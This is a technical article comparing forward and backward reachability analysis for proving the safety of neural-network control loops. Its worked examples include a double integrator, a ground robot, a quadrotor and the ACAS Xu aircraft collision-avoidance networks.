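Take a loop that halves its state at every step, and suppose that the bounds on its network leave an uncertainty of 0.1 either way. The model is

x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + e, with e between −0.1 and 0.1.

The state starts between −1 and 1, and the question is whether it can be in an unsafe interval at exactly step 5. (The intervals below lie inside the initial set, so a test that included step 0 would fail at once.)

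In forward reachability, each step halves the set's half-width and adds 0.1, so a half-width of 1 becomes 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.25 and then 0.225. In backward reachability, each step turns an interval [a, b] into [2a − 0.2, 2b + 0.2].

| Unsafe interval | Forward set at step 5 | Backward set five steps earlier | Both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.23, 0.33] | [−0.225, 0.225] | [1.16, 16.76] | Pass |
| [0.20, 0.30] | [−0.225, 0.225] | [0.20, 15.80] | Fail |

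The backward sets are about 35 times wider than the forward set, but this does not make the backward test weaker. In the first row, the forward set misses the unsafe interval by 0.005, and the backward set misses the initial set by 0.16, which is 32 times as much. Each of the five forward steps halves distances, so each backward step doubles them, including the safety margin.

In the second row, both tests fail because a state that starts at 1 and receives e = 0.1 at every step ends at 0.225, inside the unsafe interval. This is a false alarm, because the real loop has no e and its state can't be further than 0.031 from zero at step 5.

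In the double-integrator tests, the forward and backward analyses reach the same verdict from the same model, although their relative errors suggest a difference in accuracy. The computed forward set is 7.2 times as wide as the true one, while the computed backward set is 4.9 times as wide as its true set.

*Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (Wetzlinger and Althoff, 2023) gives a formula that makes the symmetry easier to see. Without a control input, the formula enlarges the target by all that the disturbances can add up to over the horizon, then multiplies it by e^(−At), which undoes the system's own motion. In the discrete example, the disturbances add up to at most 0.19375. Enlarging [0.23, 0.33] by that amount gives [0.03625, 0.52375], and multiplying by 32 gives the backward set in the table. The forward calculation divides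 the initial set by 32, which gives ±0.03125, and then enlarges it by 0.19375. In both directions, the verdict depends on whether the shrunken initial set meets the enlarged target.

Wetzlinger and Althoff computed backward reachable sets for linear systems that had no neural network and well over a hundred state variables. The running times of their algorithms grow only polynomially with the number of state variables.

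### An exception when the control is still open

The forward and backward tests agree only if the controller is fixed or the proof has to cover every control. Before training a network, an engineer might instead ask whether at least one control would avoid the obstacle. Mitchell showed that an engineer can determine this reliably with a backward calculation but not with forward sets.

In his example, a vehicle moves to the right at a speed of 1 and can steer up or down at a speed of up to 1. It starts at a horizontal position between 0 and 2, and an obstacle occupies horizontal positions from 5 to 7. Even if the vehicle starts at 2, it has three seconds to steer before it reaches the obstacle, so it can move up to 3 units up or down. If the obstacle extends 2 units above and below the centre line, the vehicle can avoid it from any starting position. If the obstacle extends 4 units each way,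 a vehicle that starts on the centre line at horizontal position 2 can't avoid it.

The forward calculation keeps a state if, for every steering choice, some starting vehicle reaches it. That vehicle may differ from one steering choice to the next, so the calculation doesn't follow what any one vehicle can do. If the vehicles start up to 2 units from the centre line, the set of these states ends at position 4 and doesn't touch the larger obstacle, so the test passes even though a collision may be unavoidable. If they start up to 4 units from the centre line, the set extends to position 6 and touches the smaller obstacle, so the test fails although every vehicle can steer clear.

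The backward calculation finds the positions from which a vehicle can't avoid the obstacle however it steers. For the smaller obstacle, this set reaches back only to position 3 and correctly excludes all the starting positions. For the larger one, it reaches back to position 1 and correctly includes some of them.

A trained network leaves no steering choice open, so this advantage doesn't carry over to safety proofs for a finished neural control loop.

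### Boxes in the linear-feedback example

The proof above assumes exact sets, so it doesn't cover boxes, which might still favor one direction. To check, we can return to the double integrator with the linear controller u = −0.4 × position − velocity.

In the forward direction, the boxes settle at a constant size, while the exact set's width is multiplied by 0.447 per step in the long run. In the backward direction, the boxes eventually widen by a factor of 5 per step, while the exact set widens by only 2.24. In both directions, the boxes' width relative to the exact set therefore grows by an average factor of about 2.24 per step (1/0.447 forward and 5/2.24 backward), so their excess area grows fivefold per step. After five steps, the excess factors were 206 forward and 237 backward. They differ because the early steps haven't yet reached the long-run rate and because the exact set turns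 as it moves.

This is true for every invertible linear loop with two state variables. Write the matrix for one step as M = [[a, b], [c, d]], with determinant D = ad − bc. Its inverse is

M⁻¹ = (1/D) × [[d, −b], [−c, a]].

The eigenvalues of a two-by-two matrix depend only on the sum of its diagonal entries and on its determinant. Swapping a with d and changing the signs of b and c alters neither, so the eigenvalues of M⁻¹ are those of M divided by D. The sizes of the boxes depend on the matrix of absolute values, and the same swap shows that the eigenvalues of |M⁻¹| are those of |M| divided by |D|.

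The largest eigenvalue of |M| determines how fast the boxes grow in the long run, and the largest eigenvalue of M determines how fast the exact set grows. Reversing the direction divides both growth factors by D, so their ratio, the excess growth, doesn't change. In the example, D is 0.2, so the growth factor rises from 1 to 5 for the boxes and from 0.447 to 2.24 for the exact set.

The symmetry can fail with three state variables. Suppose each variable's next value is 0.4 times the sum of the other two. The matrix then has no negative entries, so taking absolute values leaves it unchanged. If the initial set is a cube around the origin, each forward box is the smallest box that contains the exact set.

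The backward matrix has −1.25 on the diagonal and 1.25 everywhere else, so its signs matter. The boxes widen by a factor of 3.75 per step, but the exact set widens by a factor of only 2.5 per step in the long run. After five steps, the box is about 5.7 times too wide in every dimension and has about 180 times the volume of the smallest box that contains the exact set.

A loop that favors the backward direction is just as easy to build. If the matrix for a forward step has −0.4 on the diagonal and 0.4 elsewhere, the loop is stable. Its forward boxes still widen by 20% per step, while its backward boxes have no excess. Boxes can therefore favor either direction, depending on the signs in the loop's matrix.

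### The region where the network is relaxed

The assumption of a single fixed model also fails when the network needs relaxing. The forward and backward analyses relax the network over different regions, so they allow different steps and their tests can disagree.

The one-variable loop shows how much this matters. Suppose its uncertainty is 0.1 times the largest distance from zero in the region, rather than a fixed 0.1. This imitates a ReLU, where doubling the interval doubles the worst gap. Suppose also that the backward analysis refines its region until the region stops shrinking, so that loose control limits don't put the analysis at a disadvantage.

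The table compares this stabilising loop with one that doubles its distance from an obstacle at zero with every step. In reality, both loops are safe.

| | Stabilising loop, x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) | Avoiding loop, x(t+1) = 2 x(t) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial set | [−1, 1] | [0.2, 1] |
| Unsafe set | [0.20, 0.30], at step 5 only | [−0.1, 0.1], at any step |
| Forward analysis | [−0.078, 0.078] at step 5: passes | [−0.25, 19.4] at step 4: fails |
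| Backward analysis | [−13.3, 29.3] five steps earlier: fails | [−0.053, 0.053] one step earlier: passes |

A stabilising controller brings states together, so the forward sets shrink and each relaxation covers a smaller region than the last. The backward sets grow, and the slack grows with them. The exact backward set for the stabilising loop is [6.4, 9.6], well away from the initial set, but the computed set crosses zero three steps back and covers the whole initial set by the fifth.

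For the avoiding loop, the opposite happens. The forward sets spread out, and the slack, which depends on the most distant state, becomes large enough to pull the nearest edge back onto the obstacle. The backward sets shrink towards the obstacle's centre. After one step, the computed set lies inside the obstacle, so the analysis can stop there with a proof for every horizon.

The size of the starting region also matters, with a small initial set favoring the forward direction and a small obstacle favoring the backward one. Splitting the starting set delays the false alarms in the table but doesn't prevent them over a long enough horizon, because the slack keeps growing relative to the set.

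Most real controllers push states apart in some regions and bring them together in others. A controller that guides a vehicle around an obstacle to a goal, for example, separates states near the obstacle and brings them back together near the goal. Convex forward sets can't represent the split near the obstacle, which is one reason Rober and colleagues give for working backward.

An exact encoding of the network removes this source of disagreement, because the steps it allows don't depend on the region.

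### Contraction and rounding errors

Mitchell also raises a numerical objection to working backward that doesn't involve relaxation. Computer calculations round numbers, and he asks how a small error in a state changes along a trajectory.

For a system whose state z obeys dz/dt = f(z), a small error δ obeys approximately

dδ/dt = J δ,

where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of f (the Jacobian). Errors grow quickly if J has eigenvalues with large positive real parts. Engineers rarely build systems like that, because their behavior would be unpredictable, so forward calculations are usually well behaved.

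Running time backward changes the sign of every eigenvalue, so a system that pulls nearby trajectories together strongly, which is ideal for forward analysis, pushes them apart just as strongly in reverse. Similarly, if a sudden jump shrinks differences between states by some factor, the reversed jump magnifies them by that factor. Mitchell also identifies trajectories that graze a switching boundary as a source of error, and these are easy to overlook in the backward direction.

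Mitchell gives two examples, one of which is a small electronic circuit whose output switches at half the rate of its input. Along a simulated trajectory, after rescaling time to suit the circuit's speed, the most negative eigenvalues had real parts of around −1,000 or lower. Mitchell concludes that backward errors could grow by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰ or more, which is about 10⁴³⁴ and too large for standard double-precision arithmetic to hold. Other researchers had already verified the circuit with forward analysis. Mitchell inferred the backward failure from the eigenvalues without running a backward analysis, but with a factor that large there is little reason to doubt him.

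The other example is a rocking block that loses some of its motion at each switch. With a damping factor of 0.8, backward errors are multiplied by 1.25 at each switch. For a soft block with a damping factor of 0.001, they are multiplied by 1,000.

Mitchell showed that, for reversible systems, a forward algorithm can compute backward sets and a backward algorithm can compute forward sets. But applying a forward algorithm to the time-reversed system doesn't remove the poor conditioning, which comes from the set being computed.

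However, strong contraction doesn't always worsen the verdict. In the one-variable loop above, the backward step doubles both the errors and the margin, so their ratio is unchanged. Problems arise when a system contracts much faster in some directions than in others.

Suppose a two-state loop halves differences between states along one diagonal of the state space and shrinks them by a factor of 1,000 along the other. Five steps before a target one unit wide, the exact backward set is a strip about 10¹⁵ units long. Double-precision numbers have about 16 significant digits, so a computer can place the strip's corners only to within about 0.1. Over the same five steps, a margin of 0.001 across the strip grows to only 0.032, so the rounding error is about three times as large as the margin.

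In the extreme case, a controller can remove all differences between states. If the double integrator's control is −1 times the position minus 1.5 times the velocity, with no limit on its size, the mass comes to rest at the origin within two steps from any state. The forward set after two steps is a single point, while the backward set two steps before any target containing the origin is the whole plane. The two tests still agree, but a calculation that inverts the loop's matrix is impossible because the matrix has no inverse.

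Mitchell warns that his error analysis may not carry over to discrete systems, where approximation errors can be of a different kind. The neural loops here take discrete steps, but their states are continuous, and a backward step through a linear loop magnifies errors in the way he describes. For the double integrator with the linear controller, each backward step multiplies errors by about 2.24, or by about 56 over five steps. Rounding errors of around 10⁻¹⁶ are still negligible after that, so the large errors in the published double-integrator tests must come from boxes and relaxation. Rounding could matter for loops that combine very fast and very slow dynamics, or over much longer horizons.

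Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Mitchell on this point. Wetzlinger and Althoff build on his definitions of backward sets, and their formula contains the factor e^(−At), which becomes very large for a strongly contracting system. They also prove that shortening the time step can make the error in the disturbance part of their calculation as small as desired. This is compatible with Mitchell's warning, because shorter steps reduce the approximation error without changing how much the reversed dynamics magnify rounding errors.

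## What happened when both directions were tried on vehicles?

Much of the case for working backward comes from one experiment, in which a small robot must get past an obstacle and can go around either side. Rober and colleagues ran it for their 2022 conference paper and repeated it with newer algorithms in the journal version. The forward method raised a false alarm, while the backward methods proved the robot safe.

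### A ground robot on the dividing line

The robot's state x is its position (p_x, p_y), and the control u is its velocity over the next second, so one step is x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t). The obstacle is a square with a half-width of 1, centred on the origin, and the robot approaches from the left.

The controller is a ReLU network with two hidden layers of ten neurons. Rober and colleagues trained it on 100,000 states to imitate this velocity field:

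u_x = 1 + 2p_x/r²

u_y = p_y/r² + 2 sign(p_y) · e^z/(1 + e^z)²

where r² = p_x² + p_y² and z = −p_x/2 − 2. They clip both components to between −1 and 1.

The horizontal part carries the robot to the right and slows it down as it gets near the obstacle. The last term of the vertical part pushes the robot away from the horizontal axis, most strongly at p_x = −4. (The conference paper prints z with +2 instead of −2. That would put the strongest push behind the obstacle, so it is probably a misprint.)

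Because of sign(p_y), the field jumps at the axis. At p_x = −5, a robot just above the axis moves up at 0.47 and a robot just below it moves down at 0.47. A robot exactly on the axis heads straight for the obstacle, but u_x falls to zero at p_x = −2, so it stops one unit short. These are the positions of three robots that follow the field exactly:

| Step | Starts just above the axis | Starts on the axis | Starts just below the axis |
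|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−5, 0.01) | (−5, 0) | (−5, −0.01) |
| 3 | (−3.34, 1.56) | (−3.37, 0) | (−3.34, −1.56) |
| 6 | (−1.62, 3.43) | (−2.40, 0) | (−1.62, −3.43) |
| 8 | (0.05, 4.55) | (−2.13, 0) | (0.05, −4.55) |

At step 8, the midpoint between the outer two robots is (0.05, 0), almost at the centre of the obstacle. Any convex forward set must include this point, so even the tightest one fails the safety test, as with the V-shaped set in the earlier example.

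The initial set was a square with a half-width of 0.5, and the horizon was nine steps. With the square centred at (−5, 1), every robot starts above the axis and passes above the obstacle, and Reach-LP certified safety. With the square centred at (−5, 0), Reach-LP took 0.5 seconds, but its boxes spread to cover both routes and the obstacle between them, so it could not certify safety. BReach-LP certified this case in 2.35 seconds, using a 4 × 4 grid of cells at each step. In the journal paper, HyBReach-LP certified it in 2.0 seconds with 12 guided cells.

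The real network is continuous, so the true forward set doesn't split at the axis. If the network imitates the field well, the set is a band that bends around the left side of the obstacle, with its middle near (−2, 0) and its ends far above and below.

The backward sets have a much simpler shape. A robot that followed the field exactly would be outside the obstacle one step later, wherever it started, so the exact backward set would be empty. The network can't quite achieve this, because the field points in opposite directions on either side of the obstacle's centre and a continuous network must have a state in between where the robot barely moves. Still, the computed backward sets stayed close to the obstacle and well away from the initial set.

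The test therefore combines a very bad case for convex forward sets with a nearly ideal one for backward sets. The setup is realistic in that engineers want controllers that steer away from obstacles, but it provides little evidence about loops in which the controller draws many states towards the unsafe region.

### How strong was the forward baseline?

Reach-LP failed in the conference paper's forward runs, even though they appear to have already split the initial set into a 4 × 4 grid, the obvious remedy for the forward method. A uniform grid of that size has a cell boundary exactly on the axis, where the field jumps.

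Rober and colleagues argue that splitting would work only with a cut exactly along the boundary the network has learned, which needn't lie on the axis. Their argument seems too strong, and they don't report trying a finer grid. Because the network is continuous, a small enough cell stays small for nine steps even if it straddles the boundary, and the bounds on the network get tighter as the cell shrinks.

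The cell size needed depends on how sharply the network's output changes. If it changes from a downward push to an upward one over a strip 0.5 units high, the distance between two robots inside the strip roughly triples at each step. A cell 0.25 units high then outgrows the strip in one step, but a cell 0.001 units high stays inside it for five. A robot that leaves the strip that late is still to the left of the obstacle at step 9, so its box causes no false alarm.

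A uniform grid would need about 1,000 rows of such cells, but only the cells near the axis need to be this thin, and ten rounds of halving would produce them. Relaxation slack would require somewhat smaller cells, and each extra step in the horizon would make them about three times thinner. On this estimate, forward splitting for this robot would take a lot of computation but is possible.

A second remedy is to use sets that aren't convex. Exact forward methods for linear physics and ReLU networks already existed when Rober and colleagues wrote that they knew of no forward method that could account for the space between the two groups of trajectories. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022), which Rober and colleagues cite, mentions one from 2019 that uses star sets, and warns that it takes a lot of computation when the initial set is large.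 The ground robot has linear physics and only 20 ReLUs, so it would have been a natural candidate for this method. Zhang and Xu's hybrid zonotopes could also represent the bent band exactly, but Zhang and Xu tested them on other systems.

Rober and How (2024), in *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops*, tried much finer forward splitting on a harder robot problem. The robot's state is its position and heading. It moves at a constant speed, and the network sets its turning rate. It has to reach the origin while avoiding two round obstacles, and the proof has to cover 52 steps of 0.2 seconds.

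| Forward method | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Initial set split into 6 × 6 × 18 cells | Certified | 540 s |
| Fully symbolic calculation | Ran out of memory | – |
| Symbolic calculations on a fixed schedule | Not certified | 9.7 s |
| CARV | Certified | 9.3 s |

The split version needed 33,696 separate set calculations and all 32 gigabytes of the computer's memory, and Rober and How found a grid that worked by trial and error. CARV, their own method, relies on the fact that a loose box does no harm if there is nothing nearby to hit:

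1. It computes boxes one step at a time until one touches an obstacle.
2. It then recomputes that box symbolically from an earlier one, trying short blocks of steps first.
3. If this clears the obstacle, it goes back to the quick method. If no block up to a set maximum length is enough, it recomputes the sequence from the start in the longest blocks allowed, and gives up if the box still touches.

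The robot, network and obstacles in this test all differed from those in the on-axis test, which CARV would probably fail because it still encloses all the trajectories at each step in a single box. The result does show that a forward method can certify a long trip past obstacles, and that comparing backward analysis only with plain Reach-LP makes forward analysis look weaker than it is. Even so, the claim that forward methods can be too conservative for obstacle avoidance has spread. In the DRIP paper, Everett and colleagues cite earlier work for this claim and give it as a reason to work backward.

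### Controllers with faults

Rober and colleagues also tested whether ReBReach-LP would detect an unsafe controller. They retrained the ground robot's network with a deliberate bug that sent robots along the line p_y = −p_x towards the obstacle. They used the initial set centred at (−5, 1), from which the original controller was safe. With the bug, simulated robots reached the obstacle after six seconds. The initial set intersected the backward sets for five and six steps before reaching the obstacle, so ReBReach-LP correctly did not certify the controller.

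This is a useful check on the software, but any sound method, in either direction, would have raised the alarm.

A fault that nobody had planted tells us more. For the journal paper, Rober and colleagues built a nonlinear version of the robot in which the network outputs a speed v and a heading θ, and one step is

p_x(t+1) = p_x(t) + v cos θ, p_y(t+1) = p_y(t) + v sin θ.

The network had three hidden layers of ten ReLUs and was trained on about a million examples of the same velocity field. The mixed-integer algorithm, BReach-MILP, certified the robot for nine steps. Rober and colleagues didn't run a forward analysis, but they argue that it would behave as it did for the linear robot. This is likely for any method that encloses both routes in one box.

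The backward sets unexpectedly moved further to the right with each step back, whereas for the linear robot they had stayed close to the obstacle. This meant that some robots to the right of the obstacle, which should have been driving away from it, were turning round and driving into it. Simulations of states from the first backward set confirmed this.

The cause was that the training data represented angles as numbers from 0 to 2π. To the right of the obstacle, the robot should drive right. That heading is slightly greater than 0 just above the axis and slightly less than 2π just below it. The directions are nearly the same, but the numbers are far apart. A continuous network's output has to pass through every number in between, including π, which points left, straight at the obstacle.

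The initial set was on the left, so the robot could still pass the test. A forward analysis from that set would not have needed to cover states on the far side of the obstacle, so it might have missed the fault.

Measuring the angles from −π to π would have moved the fault to the left side, where it would have been worse. At p_x = −5, the field's headings are about 38 degrees just above the axis and −38 degrees just below it. Because the network is continuous, it would pass through 0 between them, which points towards the obstacle. Rober and colleagues expect that the backward sets would have extended left into the initial set and that the system would have been unsafe. With angles from 0 to 2π, the same headings are 38 and 322 degrees, and the network passes through 180 degrees, which sends the robot harmlessly backward.

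### A quadrotor with six state variables

The largest vehicle in the journal paper is the quadrotor from the earlier discussion of control limits, whose network has two hidden layers of 20 ReLUs. The law that the network imitates has two parts. When the quadrotor is within 2.25 units of the obstacle on every axis, the law pushes it away with an acceleration of 4 on each axis. Further out, it only steers sideways, with an acceleration of

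4/p_y − p_y/4 − 3v_y,

clipped to between −2 and 2. The quadrotor starts about five units in front of the obstacle and flies towards it at about 0.97 units per second. Its sideways position is within 0.25 units of the centre line, and 4/p_y changes sign there, so the start again straddles a dividing line.

Rober and colleagues used the test to measure how much each improvement to their software saved:

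| Version of HyBReach-LP | Time |
|---|---|
| Uniform grid, original code | 3,796 s |
| Reuses the structure of each LP | 2,064 s |
| Also skips LPs that cannot enlarge the box | 1,365 s |
| Also uses guided cells instead of the grid | 28 s |

The uniform grid needed five cells per variable, or 15,625 in total, for the proof to succeed, while guided splitting was limited to 750. Guided splitting gave most of the speedup, a factor of about 49, and the two coding changes together gave a factor of 2.8. All versions proved that the quadrotor avoids the obstacle over six steps. The first backward set already lay inside the obstacle, so stopping there would have cut the time from 28 seconds to about five, if the 28 seconds were spread evenly over all six steps.

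Six variables is still a small number. In March 2026, Akinwande and colleagues still described backward analysis as far less studied than forward analysis, partly because the known techniques scale poorly.

The proof also doesn't rule out every collision with the obstacle. The unsafe set is a box in all six variables, so it includes only velocities between −1 and 1. Flying through the obstacle at a speed of 2 doesn't count as a collision. The controller can produce speeds like that, because a single push near the obstacle changes the velocity by 4. At 4 units per second, the quadrotor could also cross the two-unit obstacle between time steps.

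Without a speed limit, it is also hard to see how the first backward set could lie inside the obstacle. Suppose the law measures positions from the obstacle's centre, and the quadrotor starts outside the obstacle, 2 units from the centre on every axis, flying towards it at a speed of 4 on each. The law decelerates it at 4 on each axis, so one second later it is at rest at the centre. The exact backward set under this law therefore includes a position outside the obstacle.

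The test description lists no speed limits. Either the analysis used some, which would further narrow what the proof covers, or the trained network deviates from the control law at high speeds.

No forward method ran on this quadrotor, so the test says how fast backward analysis has become but nothing about which direction is better.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

Bak and Tran used backward analysis on a system closer to real use, the ACAS Xu collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, ACAS Xu checks another aircraft (the intruder) and gives one of five instructions: do nothing, or turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. The original design was a very large lookup table. Researchers compressed an early version of the table by a factor of about 1,000 into 45 ReLU networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons. Which network runs depends on the previous instruction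 and on how long the aircraft will stay vertically separated.

Bak and Tran avoid relaxing these networks by changing the system slightly. Before running a network, the system rounds the aircraft's relative position, heading and speeds to a grid. All states in a grid cell then get the same instruction, which can be found by running the network once. This turns the network back into a lookup table, so its size and layer types no longer matter.

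They round the state and not the network's inputs, which are distances and angles. The aircraft turns at a constant rate between instructions, so its motion is linear in ordinary position and velocity coordinates. A linear map can carry a polytope backward exactly, and the search goes like this:

1. Divide the unsafe states, in which the two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and have no vertical separation, into cells. Pair each cell with each instruction that the aircraft might have received last.
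2. Undo one second of flight under that instruction. This gives the exact set of earlier states.
3. Run the networks on every rounded state that overlaps this set, and keep only the parts where the output is the instruction assumed in the previous step.
4. Repeat from the parts that remain. If nothing remains, no collision course leads to that cell. If a part lies more than 60,760 feet from the intruder, where the system first switches on, the search has found a collision course.

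Because the calculation is exact for the rounded system, approximation error does not build up in the sets as the search goes back in time. However, the sets can split into more and more pieces, which increases computing time.

The first search divided the unsafe states into 1,267,200 cases, covering every speed in the system's operating range. It usually found a collision course in less than a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed the starting states on the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one case the aircraft had already left the intruder's path when the system turned it back. In another, which lasted 159 seconds, the instruction changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −π to π. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the collision, so the fault may be related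 to the one in the ground robot.

These are failures under generous assumptions. The sensors are perfect, the aircraft obeys instantly, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed.

Bak and Tran proved safety when they restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof required checking 3.7 million cases, which took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. At 964 feet per second they found another collision. The proof applies only to the rounded system, but the collisions also occur in the original one. An operator could make the proof apply in practice by building the rounding into the aircraft, but this would make control slightly worse.

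Rober and colleagues object that this preprocessing can change a controller's behavior and that the method doesn't handle continuous outputs. The ground robot's network can output any velocity, so the search can't simply look for states whose output matches one of five instructions.

Random simulation was much worse than the backward search at finding rare failures. For aircraft at the same altitude, Bak and Tran ran 150 million simulations and found about 17 collisions per 1.5 million runs. The slowest intruder in any of these collisions flew at 928 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision with one flying at 390. When the aircraft started with vertical separation, simulation found an average of 0.07 collisions per 1.5 million runs.

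The comparison with forward analysis is less direct. An earlier forward study by Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) took 227 processor-hours to prove a simpler collision avoidance system safe at one pair of speeds. Bak and Tran's search covered their larger networks at the same speeds in 60.6 seconds. If all 128 virtual processors were busy, that is about two processor-hours, so the search used about 100 times less processor time, rather than the 13,000 times less obtained by comparing the raw times.

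The forward study also allowed for sensor errors, imprecise turns and pilot delay, and it spent most of its time analyzing its networks without rounding them. Some of the time saved therefore comes from easier assumptions and from simply running the networks instead of analyzing them. Direction probably matters too, because the system's operating region has nearly 15,000 times the area of the 500-foot collision circle, and a backward search can start from the circle.

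## When does it pay to divide the horizon between the two?

Forward and backward errors both grow with the number of steps, so an analyst can limit them by running each analysis over only part of the horizon. The forward analysis covers the first k steps from the initial set, and the backward analysis covers the last b steps before the unsafe set, with k + b = τ. The proof succeeds if the forward and backward sets don't overlap at step k. Akinwande and colleagues proposed this split in January 2026 in *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems*, a short paper without experiments. In March they tested it on three nonlinear loops under the name FaBRIC (Forward and Backward Reachability Integration for Certification).

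### The test and why it is sound

The split test has two conditions:

F(t) ∩ unsafe set = ∅ for every t = 0, …, k

F(k) ∩ P(−s) = ∅ for every s = 1, …, b

To see why they are enough, suppose a trajectory starts in the initial set and enters the unsafe set at some step t within the horizon.

- If t is at most k, the state at step t lies in both F(t) and the unsafe set, so the first condition fails.
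- If t is greater than k, look at the state at step k. It lies in F(k), and it leads into the unsafe set t − k steps later, so it also lies in P(−(t − k)). Because t − k is at most b, the second condition fails.

If both conditions hold, no such trajectory exists, and this remains true when the sets are over-approximations.

The second condition must cover every s because each backward set refers to an exact number of steps. If the obstacle moves, the analyst also needs a separate backward chain for each possible collision step, starting from the obstacle's position at that step. The unsafe sets in the FaBRIC tests are stationary, so one chain provides all the backward sets.

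With exact sets under one fixed model, dividing the horizon at step k does not change the safety result, because every chain of allowed steps from the initial set to the unsafe set passes through some state at step k. A split can only help by limiting the overapproximation from boxes and relaxation, or by saving computing time.

### A four-step example

The double integrator with the linear controller from the earlier examples shows how much splitting the horizon can limit the excess from boxes. Suppose the mass starts at a position between 4 and 6 with a velocity between −1 and 1. The unsafe set covers positions from 0.6 to 0.8 and velocities from −0.3 to −0.1, the horizon is four steps, and the control has no limits.

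| Steps forward + backward | Boxes that the analysis compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 0 | The forward box at step 4 has positions from −0.92 to 1.58 and velocities from −0.88 to 0.12. It contains the unsafe set. | False alarm |
| 2 + 2 | The forward box at step 2 has positions from 0.96 to 3.44. The backward boxes end at positions 0.75 (one step back) and 0 (two steps back). | Safe |
| 0 + 4 | The backward box four steps back has positions from −63 to 10 and velocities from −47.5 to 98.3. It contains the initial set. | False alarm |

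In either direction, the ratio of the box's area to the area it needs is about 1.5 after two steps and more than 20 after four. With the 2 + 2 split, the excess builds up for at most two steps. The 3 + 1 and 1 + 3 splits also succeed here.

### What FaBRIC measured

For tools that encode the network exactly, splitting the horizon also makes the largest optimisation problem smaller. The smallest aircraft controller in the FaBRIC tests has 96 neurons. Linking ten steps in one symbolic calculation would take up to 960 binary variables for the network alone, while linking eight would take up to 768 and linking two up to 192.

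Akinwande and colleagues used the cart (TORA), unicycle car and aircraft attitude benchmarks described earlier. For each benchmark, they trained three controllers with half, one and two times as many neurons as the controllers from an established verification competition. They used OvertPoly for the forward steps, combining concrete and symbolic calculations. The backward steps were fully symbolic, and they used DRiPy with refinement to compute the sets for the unsafe region.

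They tested two properties. The avoid property requires the loop to stay out of the unsafe set, and the reach property requires it to arrive in a goal set. The comparison method was OvertPoly running forward over the whole horizon. All times are in seconds:

| Benchmark and controller | Split | Forward only, both properties | FaBRIC, avoid | FaBRIC, reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, small | 15 + 5 | 1.99 | 6.41 | 10.87 |
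| TORA, medium | 15 + 5 | 2.21 | 6.61 | 10.09 |
| TORA, large | 15 + 5 | 3.29 | 8.92 | 16.70 |
| Unicycle, small | 47 + 3 | 1,303 | 292 | 281 |
| Unicycle, medium | 47 + 3 | 1,158 | 260 | 261 |
| Unicycle, large | 47 + 3 | 2,928 | 409 | 385 |
| Attitude, small | 8 + 2 | 6,980 | 4,001 | 8,365 |
| Attitude, medium | 8 + 2 | 5,823 | 3,459 | 7,350 |
| Attitude, large | 8 + 2 | 7,223 | 4,182 | 10,659 |

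The cart problem is too easy to benefit from splitting the horizon between forward and backward analysis. In a separate test of DRiPy, five backward steps with the small controller took 5.2 seconds, more than twice as long as the complete forward proof.

On the unicycle, FaBRIC proved the avoid property 4.5 times as fast as the forward-only run for the small and medium controllers, and about seven times as fast for the large one. It ran only three of the 50 steps backward and covered the other 47 with four symbolic blocks of ten steps and one of seven. If the forward-only run used five blocks of ten, both runs did the same work for the first 40 steps. In that case, shortening the last block by three steps saved at least 1,011 of the forward-only run's 1,303 seconds, so a few steps at the end can take most of the time in a forward proof.

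For the aircraft, the gain on the avoid property was a factor of about 1.7, but checking the reach property took 20 to 48% longer than the forward run.

### Why reaching a goal takes longer

The split test for a goal checks whether the forward set at step k lies entirely inside the backward set b steps before the goal. As in any proof about a goal, the backward set must be an under-approximation, because any state in it that misses the goal could also lie in the forward set.

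The one-variable loop from earlier shows how much the sets for a goal and for an obstacle can differ. Its next state is half the current one plus a disturbance between −0.1 and 0.1. Let the goal be the interval from −0.3 to 0.3. From 0.7, the next state is between 0.25 and 0.45, so the loop may or may not reach the goal. Only states between −0.4 and 0.4 are certain to reach it, but all states between −0.8 and 0.8 might. Proving that the loop reaches a goal requires the narrower interval, while proving that it avoids an obstacle in the same place requires the wider one.

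The January paper defined backward sets in the narrow way for both properties. That definition would miss some collisions in a loop with disturbances, although solving the paper's optimisation problems does give the wider set.

To compute an under-approximation, FaBRIC uses a procedure called CRISP:

1. Compute an over-approximating box of the states that could reach the goal.
2. Spread sample points evenly over the box and simulate each one to see whether it reaches the goal.
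3. Find the largest box that fits inside the convex hull of the successful points.
4. Run a forward analysis from that box. If the result lies inside the goal, the box is a valid under-approximation. If not, go back to the second step and sample from this smaller box, up to a set number of rounds.

Sampling only gives a candidate box, which the forward run in the last step verifies. On the aircraft benchmark, five steps of CRISP took 5,297 seconds with the small controller, compared with 1,166 seconds for DRiPy's over-approximation. These separate tests of CRISP and DRiPy went further back than FaBRIC did on this benchmark, but they suggest why the reach property was so much slower.

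*BURNS* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2026) describes an earlier algorithm for the same kind of set. In a reimplementation by Akinwande and colleagues, the algorithm produced sets up to 1.7 times as large as CRISP's on the cart but took at least three times as long. It found no set with any volume on the unicycle or the aircraft.

Under-approximation errors shrink the backward set, and each further step back starts from the smaller set. The cart's goal set has a volume of 0.16, and CRISP's box five steps earlier has a volume of about 0.0004. For the aircraft, the volume falls from 1 to about 0.0007. Some of this shrinkage may be real, but the paper gives no true volumes, so the error can't be measured. Either way, the forward box has to fit inside the remaining set, which is a strong reason to keep the backward part short when the property is about a goal.

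### How large the saving really is

One forward run is enough to check both properties, because the analyst can compare the same forward sets with the unsafe set and with the goal. FaBRIC needs two backward runs, one for each property. Together, those two runs were 2.2 to 3.7 times as fast as the forward run on the unicycle, but they took 1.8 to 2.1 times as long on the aircraft and about eight times as long on the cart.

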